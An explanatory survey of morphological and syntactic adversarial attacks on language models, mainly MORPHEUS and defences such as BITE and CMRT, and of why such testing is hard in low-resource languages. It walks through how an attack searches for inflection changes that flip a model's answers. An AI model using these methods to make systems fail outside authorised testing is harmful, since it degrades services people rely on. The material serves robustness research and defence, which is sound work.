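# Syntactic and morphological attacks on language models, and why they are hard to test in low-resource languages

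## Inflection, sentence structure and adversarial testing: the background

Syntactic and morphological attacks test language models by changing the structure of a sentence or the form of a word (*walks* to *walked*). The tester keeps the meaning close enough that a human reader would still give the same answer, then checks whether the model's answer changes. Doing this automatically for thousands of sentences requires software that encodes the language's grammar, and for most languages that software is weak or missing.

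In *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2025) studied models in twelve Indian languages. They designed an attack that replaces words with other inflected forms, but could not evaluate it because they lacked the linguistic resources.

### Adversarial edits

Text that reaches a model often contains errors because people mistype and scanning software misreads letters. An adversarial edit, by contrast, is a small change to an input that a tester picks to make a model fail, although a human reader would still give the original answer. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) also distinguishes everyday corruption from attacks that search for the small edit that best serves some objective.

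Small edits still lower the accuracy of large models. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to prompt changes, found that typos and spacing changes lowered the scores of even the largest models it tested by several points. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic has since superseded, lost about as much accuracy as models with public weights. Paraphrases written by a language model lowered scores much less and occasionally raised them.

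In black-box testing, the tester sees only what the model puts out: a label, or a score for each label. (In white-box testing, the tester can also read the model's internal parameters and use them to calculate which change would do most damage.) Here is a black-box attack in miniature, with invented numbers. A classifier sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and it gives *The waiter ignored the guests* a probability of 0.80 of being negative. The tester first looks for the word that matters most. One common method, which Lent (2025), in *Beyond Weaponization*, describes for an English attack called TextFooler, is to delete each word in turn and see how far the score falls. As long as the label stays the same, the importance of a word $w$ in a sentence $x$ is

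$$I(w) = P(\text{negative} \mid x) - P(\text{negative} \mid x \text{ without } w)$$

Deleting *waiter* lowers the score to 0.78, so its importance is 0.02. Deleting *ignored* lowers it to 0.55, so its importance is 0.25, and the tester tries variants of that word. The misspelling *ignroed* gives 0.61, which is still negative, but the present tense *ignores* gives 0.46, which flips the label to positive. The attack has succeeded, because no human reader would take *The waiter ignores the guests* as praise.

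The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that an attack turns wrong. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio-based attacks, explains that including answers that were already wrong would inflate the rate with the model's ordinary errors. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 reviews right and the attack flips 20 of those, the rate is 20/80, or 25%.

Not all papers define the term this way, though. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it, which gives 20 points in the same example (assuming the wrong answers stay wrong). *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides the successful attacks by all sampled examples, which also gives 20%. The gap between the definitions grows as the model gets weaker. With 40 correct answers and 20 flips, the definition above gives 50%, while the other two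 still give 20. Since models tend to start from lower accuracy in languages with little data, the choice of definition can change how such a language compares with English.

### Four levels of edit

Edits range from single letters to whole sentences. The same review looks like this at each level:

- Character: *The waiter ignroed the guests.*
- Word form: *The waiter ignores the guests.*
- Word choice: *The waiter neglected the guests.*
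- Sentence structure: *It was the guests that the waiter ignored.*

Most surveys of the field have three levels rather than four. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), for example, sorts attacks into character, word and sentence level. This would put changes of word form and word choice in the same category, although they require different information. A program needs a source of synonyms to replace *ignored* with *neglected*, but to replace it with *ignores*, it needs to relate the two forms to the same verb and to the right tense and person.

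These levels overlap, because a substituted synonym must also have the right ending. Lent extended TextFooler to 70 languages, many of which lack the software to check this, and one of the Danish examples contains a wrongly inflected synonym. Character edits need the least software, but they don't always transfer between languages either. Lent points out that replacing a random character, which looks like a typo in English, can change the meaning of a Chinese sentence.

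### Inflection

Inflection changes a word's form to mark grammatical features, such as tense, number, case or person, without making a new word. A word's dictionary form is its lemma, and the full set of a lemma's inflected forms is its paradigm. *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of the English verb *prove*, whose paradigm has five slots: *prove*, *proves*, *proved*, *proven* and *proving*.

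Unlike inflection, derivation makes a new word. *A Word Grammar of Turkish with Morphophonemic Rules* gives the chain *çöz* ("solve"), *çözüm* ("solution"), *çözümle* ("bring to a solution"), in which each added suffix produces a word with its own dictionary entry. This matters to testers because an inflected form of a verb usually keeps the verb's core meaning, but a derived word may not.

An edit also cannot change grammatical features that belong to the word itself. McCarthy and colleagues note that the German and Spanish words for *onion* are feminine in every context. An edit can make either word plural but not masculine.

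Kann, McCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *The SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task on Unsupervised Morphological Paradigm Completion*, treat a paradigm as what comes out when one function is applied to the same lemma once for each slot. For a lemma $L$ with $n$ slots, that gives the list

$$f(L, t_1),\ f(L, t_2),\ \dots,\ f(L, t_n)$$

Here $t_1$ is the bundle of features for the first slot (say, past tense), $t_2$ is the bundle for the second, and so on. The function $f$ turns a lemma and a bundle of features into a word form. An inflectional edit keeps $L$ fixed and replaces one bundle of features with another.

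How many swaps are possible depends heavily on the language. English *speak* has *speak*, *speaks*, *spoke*, *spoken* and *speaking*. The Finnish verb *puhua*, with the same meaning, has separate forms for "I speak" (*puhun*), "you speak" (*puhut*) and "he or she speaks" (*puhuu*), then another set for the past (*puhuin*, "I spoke"), and it goes on from there. Kann and colleagues counted the slots in verb paradigms from UniMorph, a collection of inflection tables in many languages under one feature scheme:

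| Language | Slots per verb | Slots after merging those with identical forms |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 5 |
| German | 29 | 20 |
| Kannada | 85 | 59 |
| Turkish | 120 | 120 |
| Finnish | 141 | 141 |
| Basque | 1,659 | 1,658 |

A tester who wants to replace one English verb form has at most four others to try, while a tester working in Finnish has 140, though many of these will be ungrammatical in any given sentence. According to *Resources for Turkish Dependency Parsing* (2020), a Turkish verb can mark eight or nine inflectional categories at once, about twice the average maximum across 145 other languages. An extreme case is Archi, a language of the Caucasus, for which McCarthy and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,500,000 slots per verb.

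These counts are only a rough guide, because they depend on who made the table and what they left out. The Turkish table in *UniMorph 2.0* (2018) has 3,579 lemmas and 275,460 forms. In *UniMorph 4.0* (2022) it has the same number of lemmas but 570,420 forms, so the average rose from about 77 forms per lemma to about 159, although the language had not changed. Published figures for Tamil verbs vary even more. *Morphology and Syntax of the Tamil Language* (2024) reports counts of 21 forms per verb for teaching purposes, 254 from a corpus of contemporary texts, close to 600, and up to 8,000 when derivation is included.

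Collecting inflected forms from ordinary text instead of tables mostly fails for languages with large paradigms, because most forms are rare. Kann and colleagues searched Bible translations for the forms of 100 verbs in each language. They found 127 of the 500 English forms but only 497 of the 14,100 Finnish forms, even though the Finnish text was almost three times as long. Half of the verbs in each list did not occur at all, which explains some of the missing forms but not the difference between the languages. Native speakers can inflect words they have never seen, as Berko showed with invented words such as *wug* in a classic 1958 experiment that McCarthy and colleagues recount. A program needs a similar ability to produce arbitrary forms.

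### Dependency trees and the four tools

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and names the relation. In *The waiter ignored the guests*, the verb *ignored* is the root, the one word that depends on no other. *Waiter* depends on *ignored* as its subject, *guests* depends on it as its object, and each *the* depends on the noun after it as a determiner. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) formally require that the tree have a single root, that every other word have exactly one head (the word it depends on), and that exactly one path lead from the root to each word.

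A program can use the tree to make the structural edit from the list above automatically. It finds the object of the root verb and moves it, along with everything that depends on it (here, *the*), into the frame *It was ... that*. If the tree wrongly labels *waiter* as the object, the program produces a sentence such as *It was the waiter that the guests ignored*, which no longer means what the original did.

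Four kinds of program do the work behind such edits:

- A part-of-speech tagger takes a sentence and labels each word as noun, verb, adjective and so on. It labels *guests* a noun.
- A morphological analyser takes a word form and returns its lemma and grammatical features. From *ignored* it returns *ignore*, past tense.
- An inflector works in the other direction, and is the function $f$ from the formula above. From *ignore* plus third person singular present it returns *ignores*.
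- A dependency parser takes a sentence and returns a dependency tree.

An analyser often returns several analyses of a word and cannot choose between them. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) shows the entries for the English form *saw*: the past tense of *see*, the singular noun *saw*, and two forms of the verb *to saw*. A program that picks *to saw* and then uses an inflector to produce the present tense will turn *She saw the film* into *She saws the film*. The tagger can rule out the noun, but the other readings are all verbs, so choosing between them requires context. Turkish suffixes create the same ambiguity. *Resources for Turkish Dependency Parsing* lists several analyses of the form *alın*, including the commands "get offended", "please take" and "get taken".

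Parsers learn from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with checked syntactic analyses. People either write the analyses themselves or correct a parser's output, and both are slow. The largest open collection, Universal Dependencies (UD), uses one annotation scheme with 37 relations for treebanks in many languages.

Inflection and sentence structure overlap. English shows who did what to whom mainly by word order, while many other languages use endings. Jurafsky and Martin give the Basque sentence *Ekaitzak itsasontzia hondoratu du*, "The storm has sunk the ship", where the word for *storm* has a case ending that marks it as the subject. Changing a case ending in Basque can therefore change who did what to whom, as swapping two nouns does in English. A tester cannot assume that an inflectional edit is harmless just because changing a tense in an English review usually is.

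### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little text, annotated data or software for language processing, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two official languages with about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The first had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in two major catalogues of language data. The second had 5,500 articles and 2 items.

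Researchers usually cite the scale by Joshi and colleagues, who sorted almost 2,500 languages into six classes. They classified languages by the number of labelled datasets listed in catalogues and the amount of unlabelled text, which they measured using Wikipedia pages.

| Class | Name | Data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
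| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Navajo |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Underdogs | Text comparable to class 5, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

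Bengali, one of the twelve Indian languages in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, is in class 3 despite having well over 200 million speakers. Finnish has around five million speakers, and *UniMorph 2.0* lists 57,642 lemmas for it.

Outside this scale, people apply the label loosely. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that described the languages they studied as low-resource and found little agreement on what the term means. A lack of data was the most common criterion, but papers also cited missing software, few native speakers, few trained researchers or a lack of money. One paper they quote calls Quechua low-resource while noting that it has millions of speakers. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) objects that the field applies the term to any language other than English; its author, a native Finnish speaker,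 would never apply it to Finnish. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers "low-resourced" because the condition is not inherent to a language and can change. That seems right, and it is a reason to check the date of any claim that a tool does not exist.

Even the Joshi classes are only a rough guide for someone planning an attack, because they are based on counts of datasets and Wikipedia pages and don't directly measure whether a language has parsers or inflectors. Nigatu and colleagues compare languages within the same class and find large differences. Warlpiri, in Australia, and Dahalo, in Kenya, are both in class 0, but Warlpiri has some language software, including a program for exploring its dictionary. In class 1, Cherokee has better digital support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, even though Cherokee has about 2,000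 speakers and Kalaallisut about 50,000.

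## Attacks that change the inflection of words

The best-known attack on inflection is MORPHEUS, which Tan, Joty and colleagues built for English in *It's Morphin' Time!* (2020). They wanted to know how models treat people who speak English as a second language, or who speak a dialect such as Singapore English, where *He want to see how we talk* is a normal sentence. MORPHEUS imitates these speakers by changing the forms of nouns, verbs and adjectives, searching for the forms that reduce a particular model's performance the most.

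### How the search works

The search follows the model's loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. For a model $f$ and a sentence $x$ with the correct answer $y$, MORPHEUS looks for

$$x' = \arg\max_{x_c} \mathcal{L}(y, f(x_c))$$

Here $x_c$ stands for any version of the sentence with changed inflections, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $x'$ is the version with the highest loss. Trying every version would take too long, so the algorithm goes through the sentence one word at a time:

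1. Split the sentence into words and punctuation marks. A program called sacremoses does this.
2. Label each word with its part of speech, using the tagger from NLTK, a widely used language toolkit.
3. Go to the first noun, verb or adjective, find its lemma and list the lemma's other forms. LemmInflect, an English lemmatiser and inflector, does both.
4. Put each form into the sentence in turn, run the model and note the loss. Keep the form that raises the loss most, or the original word if no form raises it.
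5. Stop if the model's score on the task has fallen to zero. Otherwise go to the next noun, verb or adjective, leaving the earlier edits in place.
6. If the model survives to the end of the sentence, run the search again from the last word to the first.

In step 3, MORPHEUS normally considers only forms with the same part of speech as the original. In *There's a jumping duck*, it may change *duck* to *ducks* but not to *ducked*.

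One of the published examples is the question *When is the suspended team scheduled to return?* The model had to find the answer in a passage of text, and it correctly answered "2018". MORPHEUS turned the question into *When are the suspended team schedule to returned?*, and the model replied that the passage contained no answer. The paper prints only the first and last versions, but it is easy to reconstruct what the search had to choose from (assuming that the tagger labels *suspended* as a verb):

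| Word | Other forms to try | Form in the final question |
|---|---|---|
| is | be, am, are, was, were, been, being | are |
| suspended | suspend, suspends, suspending | suspended |
| team | teams | team |
| scheduled | schedule, schedules, scheduling | schedule |
| return | returns, returned, returning | returned |

That makes 17 candidate sentences in one pass. By the time the search reaches *scheduled*, it is testing *schedule* in a question that already contains *are*, so the damage can build up. Tan and colleagues also tried a parallel version, which tests each word separately in the original sentence and then combines the most damaging inflections. It is faster, but on questions that had an answer, it lowered the score of SpanBERT, a language model from 2019, from 88.5 to 74.4, while the sequential version lowered it to 69.5. The two versions were about equally effective in translation.

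MORPHEUS is a black-box attack, but it needs a score that changes gradually. The usual measures for question answering stay at their maximum for most edits and then drop suddenly, so they don't show which edits are bringing the search closer to a failure. A tester who sees only the final answer of a commercial model has the same problem.

### How many queries it takes

Suppose a sentence has six content words with four alternative forms each. The first pass takes $6 \times 4 = 24$ queries to the model, and the second takes up to 24 more. Testing every combination would take $5^6 = 15{,}625$ queries, since each word has five possible forms. However, the two-pass search can miss edits that work only together. If changing the second word has no effect until the fifth word has also changed, the first pass will not change the second word.

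Tan and colleagues did not worry about the number of queries, because an English word usually has fewer than five possible inflections. The number becomes a problem in languages with large paradigms. Using the counts of verb forms given earlier, six Finnish verbs with 140 alternatives each would take 840 queries per pass, and six Basque verbs would take 9,942. Few sentences contain six verbs, so these are upper limits. Still, at the Basque rate, 1,000 test sentences would need almost ten million queries, and a tester who pays for each query would have to try only a sample of the forms.

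Large paradigms also weaken the safeguard in step 3. Keeping the part of speech fixed rules out most changes of meaning in English, but it does not stop a harmful change of case in a language such as Basque. And the more forms the search can try, the likelier it is that one of them will break the model, which makes success rates hard to compare between languages. (A later version of MORPHEUS covers eleven languages and runs into this problem.)

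### What the attack did to the models of 2020

Tan and colleagues compared MORPHEUS with a baseline that gives every noun, verb and adjective a random inflection. This baseline is needed to separate the damage caused by MORPHEUS's search from the damage caused by bad grammar in general.

They tested question answering on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes questions the passages don't answer. They scored the answers with F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. For English-to-French translation, they used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Both scores range from 0 to 100. The question-answering rows below cover only answerable questions.

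| Task and model | Original text | Random forms | MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: BERT, trained on answerable questions only | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| Questions: BERT, trained on both kinds | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| Questions: SpanBERT, trained on both kinds | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Translation: ConvS2S | 40.8 | 27.7 | 17.3 |
| Translation: Transformer-big | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

For SpanBERT, the random forms did only about a fifth as much damage as the search, but in translation they did more than half as much. Some of the drop in translation scores does not reflect model errors. BLEU compares the output with a translation of the original sentence, so a model loses points for faithfully translating *strikes* where the original had *struck*. The search in this experiment used BLEU (or a similar measure) instead of the loss, so it would have selected such cases along with real failures.

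There were many real failures, however. When two inflections were changed in a sentence about Israeli warplanes, Transformer-big produced a French sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Congo. It returned the English text untranslated for about 1.4% of the test set.

The models that had learned to output "no answer" were the most fragile. Tan and colleagues conjecture, but did not directly test, that learning to reject questions leaves less room around each correct answer, so a small change more easily pushes a question into the "no answer" region.

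Edits that MORPHEUS found for one model did less harm to others. BERT, trained on both kinds of questions, scored 57.5 against edits made for it, but 70.1 against edits made for a version of SpanBERT. Reusing the same edited sentences on every new model will therefore tend to make the new models look more robust than a fresh search would.

To check whether the edits were plausible, Tan and colleagues took 130 of the most damaging examples from each dataset and had three crowd workers rate each one. The workers judged who could have written the sentence and how likely it was to mean the same as the original. The options for possible authors included second-language speakers and beginners, so that workers would consider them. In 93% of ratings of the edited questions, workers from the general pool judged the meaning at least somewhat likely to be the same, and in 6% they judged that no human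 would have written the sentence. Native speakers of American English were stricter, at 84% and 14%. Changes from *is* or *are* to *am* or *been* made up 48% of the implausible edits.

These ratings support the claim that people could understand most of the sentences, but they do not show that second-language speakers make these particular errors. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the search finds the errors that most lower a given model's performance, and those may be rare in real writing. The section on valid edits covers whether an ungrammatical edit is a fair test.

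### Training against the attack

The obvious defence is to show the model such errors during training. Running MORPHEUS on a whole training set would take too long, so Tan and colleagues counted how often each type of inflection (plural noun, *-ing* form and so on) appeared in the successful attacks. They then made four altered copies of each training example, with inflections chosen at random in those proportions, and trained the finished model for one more pass through the data.

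This worked well for question answering. SpanBERT's score on the original answerable questions fell slightly, from 88.5 to 86.8, but a fresh MORPHEUS attack lowered the new model's score only to 82.8, compared with 69.5 for the original model. In translation, the score under a fresh attack rose from 20.6 to 31.4, while the score on normal text fell by about three points. The proportions came from attacks on the same evaluation sets later used to measure the improvement, so the gain on unfamiliar text might be smaller.

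### Base-Inflection Encoding

A second defence changes how the model reads text. A language model's tokeniser first cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, choosing them by how often they occur, without regard to grammar. It might cut *danced* into *dance* and *d*, but *dancing* into *danc* and *ing*, and it might keep *took* as a single piece with no visible connection to *take*. The model then has to learn from examples that these pieces are related.

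*Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) proposed Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE). Before the ordinary tokeniser runs, BITE replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its lemma, followed by a symbol for the inflection. *Took* becomes *take* plus a symbol for the past tense, and *taking* becomes *take* plus a symbol for the *-ing* form. If an attack changes *took* to *taking*, the model still receives *take*, and only the symbol after it differs.

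They tested BITE with BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MORPHEUS attacked each version of the model separately:

| Test | Version | Original text | Under MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable questions (F1) | Ordinary tokeniser | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| | With BITE | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| MultiNLI (% correct) | Ordinary tokeniser | 83.4 | 58.7 |
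| | With BITE | 83.0 | 76.1 |

On MultiNLI, the extra epoch of training on altered examples did better than BITE, which also got an extra epoch, when the test sentences came from the same kinds of text as the training data (83.9% against 81.1%), but worse on other kinds of text (75.8% against 81.0%). This makes sense because the model learns from errors in the sentences it trains on, while BITE applies the same rule to any text.

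In another experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced all the inflection symbols with one meaningless symbol, so that the model could no longer tell *take* from *took*. On MultiNLI, this raised accuracy under attack from 76.1% to 80.2% and lowered accuracy on normal text by less than a point. English-German translation also became more robust, but its score on normal text fell from 29.6 to 28.1. A model that ignores inflection completely can become almost immune to this attack, but it loses information that some tasks need. The loss would presumably be much greater in a language that marks subjects and objects with case endings.

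BITE needs the same tools as the attack, the NLTK tagger and LemmInflect. This probably makes the defence look more effective than it is, because LemmInflect can usually recover the lemma of a form that it produced itself. Both the attack and the defence work only in languages that have a tagger and a lemmatiser. Even in English, the tagger makes mistakes. In *it could turns out even better*, it labelled *turns* as a singular noun, so BITE left the word unchanged. Taggers learn from mostly correct text, but BITE uses one to label text in which an attack has introduced errors.

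### From text to speech

Researchers still use MORPHEUS. Issam, Semerci and colleagues used it in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) to check that findings about how translation models handle wrong articles, prepositions and noun numbers also hold for other errors. In *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026), they adapted the attack to models that translate speech directly into written text.

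MORPHEUS cannot swap words inside a sound recording, so Issam and colleagues edited the written transcripts. They used a text translation model to search for damaging inflections, then had a speech synthesiser read the edited transcripts aloud. They also filtered out forms that sound the same as the original. In French, for example, *parle*, *parles* and *parlent* (different persons of "speak") are pronounced alike, so swapping them changes the text but not the sound.

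The table below gives BLEU scores for their baseline speech model. Both middle columns use synthetic speech, so the difference between them is not due to the synthetic voice.

| Translation | Correct transcripts | Transcripts edited by the attack | Edited, after CMRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.3 | 14.4 | 17.6 |
| English to Catalan | 32.7 | 19.7 | 23.6 |
| English to Arabic | 19.2 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
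| French to English | 27.9 | 20.5 | 25.2 |

The last column shows the effect of their defence, CMRT, which first trains a model to represent a spoken word and its written form in nearly the same way. During further training, it replaces the representation of some spoken words with that of a wrongly inflected written word. The model thus learns to handle errors in speech without being trained on speech that contains them. Training directly on synthetic speech with errors raised scores under attack by a further 1.4 points on average, but it lowered scores on the original recordings by 3.6 points, compared with only 0.6 for the final training stage of CMRT.

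The drops in the table have the same weakness as the earlier translation results, because BLEU still compares the output with a translation of the unedited sentence. The speech version also needs a speech synthesiser and a source of pronunciations, in addition to the tagger and inflector that the written version needs. Issam and colleagues tested only English and French as spoken languages, and both have all four.

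### What current models do with inflection errors

The models that MORPHEUS successfully attacked in 2020 are much smaller than current ones, so the scores may not apply to them. Newer studies have tested large models on non-standard English, but they change inflection along with other features of the language, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of inflection.

*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite test questions in 18 dialects of English and 20 kinds of learner English. Some of the rules change inflection. One turns *66 fish* into *66 fishs*, and another turns *twice as many cars* into *twice as many car*. Other rules drop prepositions or change the sentence structure, and the learner versions also use simpler vocabulary.

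The dialect versions lowered scores only slightly on most tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 96.1% correct to an average of 94.0%. It scored 76.7% on the versions in basic learner English, but this drop is more likely to have happened because the rewriting made roughly a fifth of the problems impossible to solve as intended than because the model struggled with learner English. Six of the seven models scored between 74.9% and 76.7% on these versions, although their original scores ranged from 91.1% to 96.4%. If learner English were the difficulty, the stronger models should have struggled less. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.6% on basic learner English, below the 50% expected from guessing.

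An automatic checker was supposed to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, but human annotators found that about one in six of the rewrites it accepted had changed the meaning.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, applied the same rewriting method to newer models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ChatGPT-5.2's score fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on which native language the rewriting imitated. Severe typos lowered it only to 80.8%. The rewritten questions came from Trans-EnV, so the doubts about damaged questions apply here too, and the drops from rewriting are best read as an upper limit on the effect of learner grammar.

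Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a different design in *Lost in Translation* and found a much smaller role for grammar. They took real requests for writing help and had a model translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of skill. A second model rated each request from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. Zhou and colleagues then collected answers from 34 open-weight models and looked at which of these ratings predicted answer quality.

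Content and mechanics mattered more for answer quality than grammar and vocabulary. Among requests with similar meanings, better grammar even went with slightly worse answers. Overall, one extra point on a dimension predicted a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point quality scale. A model also did the quality ratings, which agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.55). Grammar errors also do little harm in requests for writing help, because a wrong tense rarely changes what the user wants.

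The small dialect effects and the weak role of grammar suggest that large models cope fairly well with occasional inflection errors in English, but this is a guess based on tests of other things. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tests robustness at each level of language, on models up to GPT-5, yet it leaves out inflection. Its morphology tests replace a simple word with a derived or compound one, such as *new* with *brand-new*. A direct test would run a search like MORPHEUS on a current model and have people confirm that each successful edit leaves the correct answer unchanged.

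Outside English the evidence is thinner and the models are older. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one word in each sentence and asked two small multilingual models to guess it. They then replaced every word with its lemma and tried again, with the lemma of the hidden word as the correct answer. The lemmas came from UD treebanks, so the test did not need an analyser. These are the results for XLM-R, the newer of the two models:

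| Language | Words that differ from their lemma | Correct guesses, original | Correct guesses, lemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| English | 19% | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| German | 34% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Spanish | 35% | 33.8% | 18.1% |
| Russian | 56% | 29.3% | 12.6% |

Removing inflection reduced accuracy most in the more heavily inflected languages. This edit is much cruder than changing one or two forms, and it changes the correct answer as well as the sentence, so the result does not show how these models would handle a single wrong ending. The test gave no usable result for Turkish, the most heavily inflected language that Feldman and colleagues tried. The tokenisers cut many Turkish words into more than six pieces, the limit for the test, and the models guessed so few of the remaining words correctly that accuracy could hardly fall further.

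*MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether models can produce inflected forms in Modern Greek, because existing Greek tests mainly covered factual knowledge. A model that scores well on it may still misunderstand a sentence that contains a wrongly inflected word.

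## Attacks that change the structure of sentences

Structural attacks move words and phrases around and usually have to change some word forms as well, whereas MORPHEUS changes only word forms and leaves the words in place. Papers use "syntactic attack" for three different things. Some attacks apply a grammatical rule to a dependency tree, for example to turn an active sentence into a passive one. Others use a model to paraphrase the sentence to fit a chosen pattern. A third kind targets the parser, swapping a few words without changing the sentence's structure to try to make the parser produce a wrong tree.

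### From active to passive, step by step

Take the sentence *The waiter ignored the guests at the window*, where the guests are the ones at the window. A program can make it passive like this:

1. Find the root of the tree, *ignored*.
2. Find the root's subject (*waiter*) and its object (*guests*). If there is no object, stop.
3. Collect everything that depends on each of these two words, directly or indirectly. This gives *the waiter* and *the guests at the window*.
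4. Put the object phrase before the verb and the subject phrase after it.
5. Choose the auxiliary. *Ignored* is in the past tense and *guests* is plural, so the right form of *be* is *were*.
6. Replace the verb with its past participle, which for *ignore* is again *ignored*.
7. Put *by* in front of the old subject.

The result is *The guests at the window were ignored by the waiter*.

The first four steps need only the tree, but steps 5 and 6 also need a morphological analyser and an inflector. This isn't obvious from the example because the past tense and past participle of *ignore* are both *ignored*. If the verb were *wrote*, a program that skipped step 6 would produce *The bill was wrote by the waiter*. Pronouns also change form, as when *She ignored them* becomes *They were ignored by her*.

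Forming the passive takes more changes in languages with case endings. The German sentence *Der Kellner ignorierte den Gast* ("The waiter ignored the guest") becomes *Der Gast wurde von dem Kellner ignoriert*. The article before *Gast* changes from *den* to *der* because the guest is now the subject, and the article before *Kellner* changes from *der* to *dem* because *von* ("by") requires the dative case. A program with a perfect parse tree but no inflector could not produce this sentence. Some languages have no passive, so this edit is impossible in them.

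Mistakes in the tree are harder to notice than mistakes in the verb form:

| Parser's mistake | What the program writes |
|---|---|
| Swaps the labels of subject and object | *The waiter was ignored by the guests at the window.* |
| Attaches *at the window* to *ignored* instead of *guests* | *The guests were ignored at the window by the waiter.* |
| Labels *night* as the object in *The waiter worked all night* | *All night was worked by the waiter.* |

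The first two outputs are grammatical, so a grammar checker would accept them even though the first reverses the meaning and the second no longer identifies which guests the waiter ignored. If the parser picks the wrong root, the program edits the wrong clause or finds no object to move.

In this example, the parser has to get at least four decisions right: the root, the subject, the object and the attachment of *at the window*. Suppose it gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole edit is then correct with probability $p^4$, which is 81% for $p = 0.95$ but only 24% for $p = 0.70$. Real parsing errors tend to cluster in the same sentences, so these figures are probably too pessimistic, but they show how quickly a mediocre parser becomes useless for such edits.

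Researchers have made matched active and passive sentences in languages other than English. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) used 200 pairs in each of ten languages to study how attention inside language models changes between active and passive sentences. All ten languages, including French and Japanese, are well-resourced.

### Crop and rotate

Two simpler tree edits, cropping and rotation, need no inflector. *Data Augmentation via Dependency Tree Morphing for Low-Resource Languages* (Şahin and Steedman, 2019) borrows them from image processing, where people crop and rotate pictures to get more training data. The paper uses them to create more training sentences for part-of-speech taggers, not to attack models.

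Their example is the Turkish sentence *Babası ona bir mektup yazdı*, "Her father wrote her a letter". The verb *yazdı* ("wrote") comes last, and three phrases depend on it: *babası* ("her father"), *ona* ("to her") and *bir mektup* ("a letter"). Cropping produces three short sentences, each with the verb and one of these phrases, such as *Babası yazdı* ("Her father wrote"). Rotation keeps all the words but changes the order of the phrases around the verb, as in *Bir mektup yazdı babası ona*.

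With $n$ movable phrases, there are $n$ crops. For rotation, the verb can move as well, so there are

$$(n+1)!$$

possible orders, which for the Turkish sentence is $4! = 24$, including the original. The number grows fast, so Şahin and Steedman moved only subjects, objects, indirect objects and oblique phrases (such as *at the window* when it depends on the verb), and only those attached directly to the root. They then picked $n$ of the possible orders at random.

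Rotation suits languages such as Turkish, Finnish and Latin, whose case endings let speakers vary the word order, but it does not suit English. *A systematic comparison of methods for low-resource dependency parsing* (Vania et al., 2019), which used the same edits to train parsers, shows that rotating *She wrote me a letter* can give *She me wrote a letter*. That error is easy to see, but rotation can also produce a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. *The waiter ignored the guests* has six possible orders, and one of them, *The guests ignored the waiter*, swaps who ignored whom. Apart from the original, the other four are not normal English sentences.

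The tagging results mostly follow this pattern. In Lithuanian, which has a rich case system, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.3% with the best rotation setting. Both edits helped in most of the Slavic languages, rotation slightly more than cropping. The Germanic languages (Afrikaans, Danish and Gothic) showed no consistent gain. But the largest improvement, from 62.8% to 76.4%, was in Irish. The Irish training set contained only 121 trees, so a shortage of data probably mattered at least as much as case endings.

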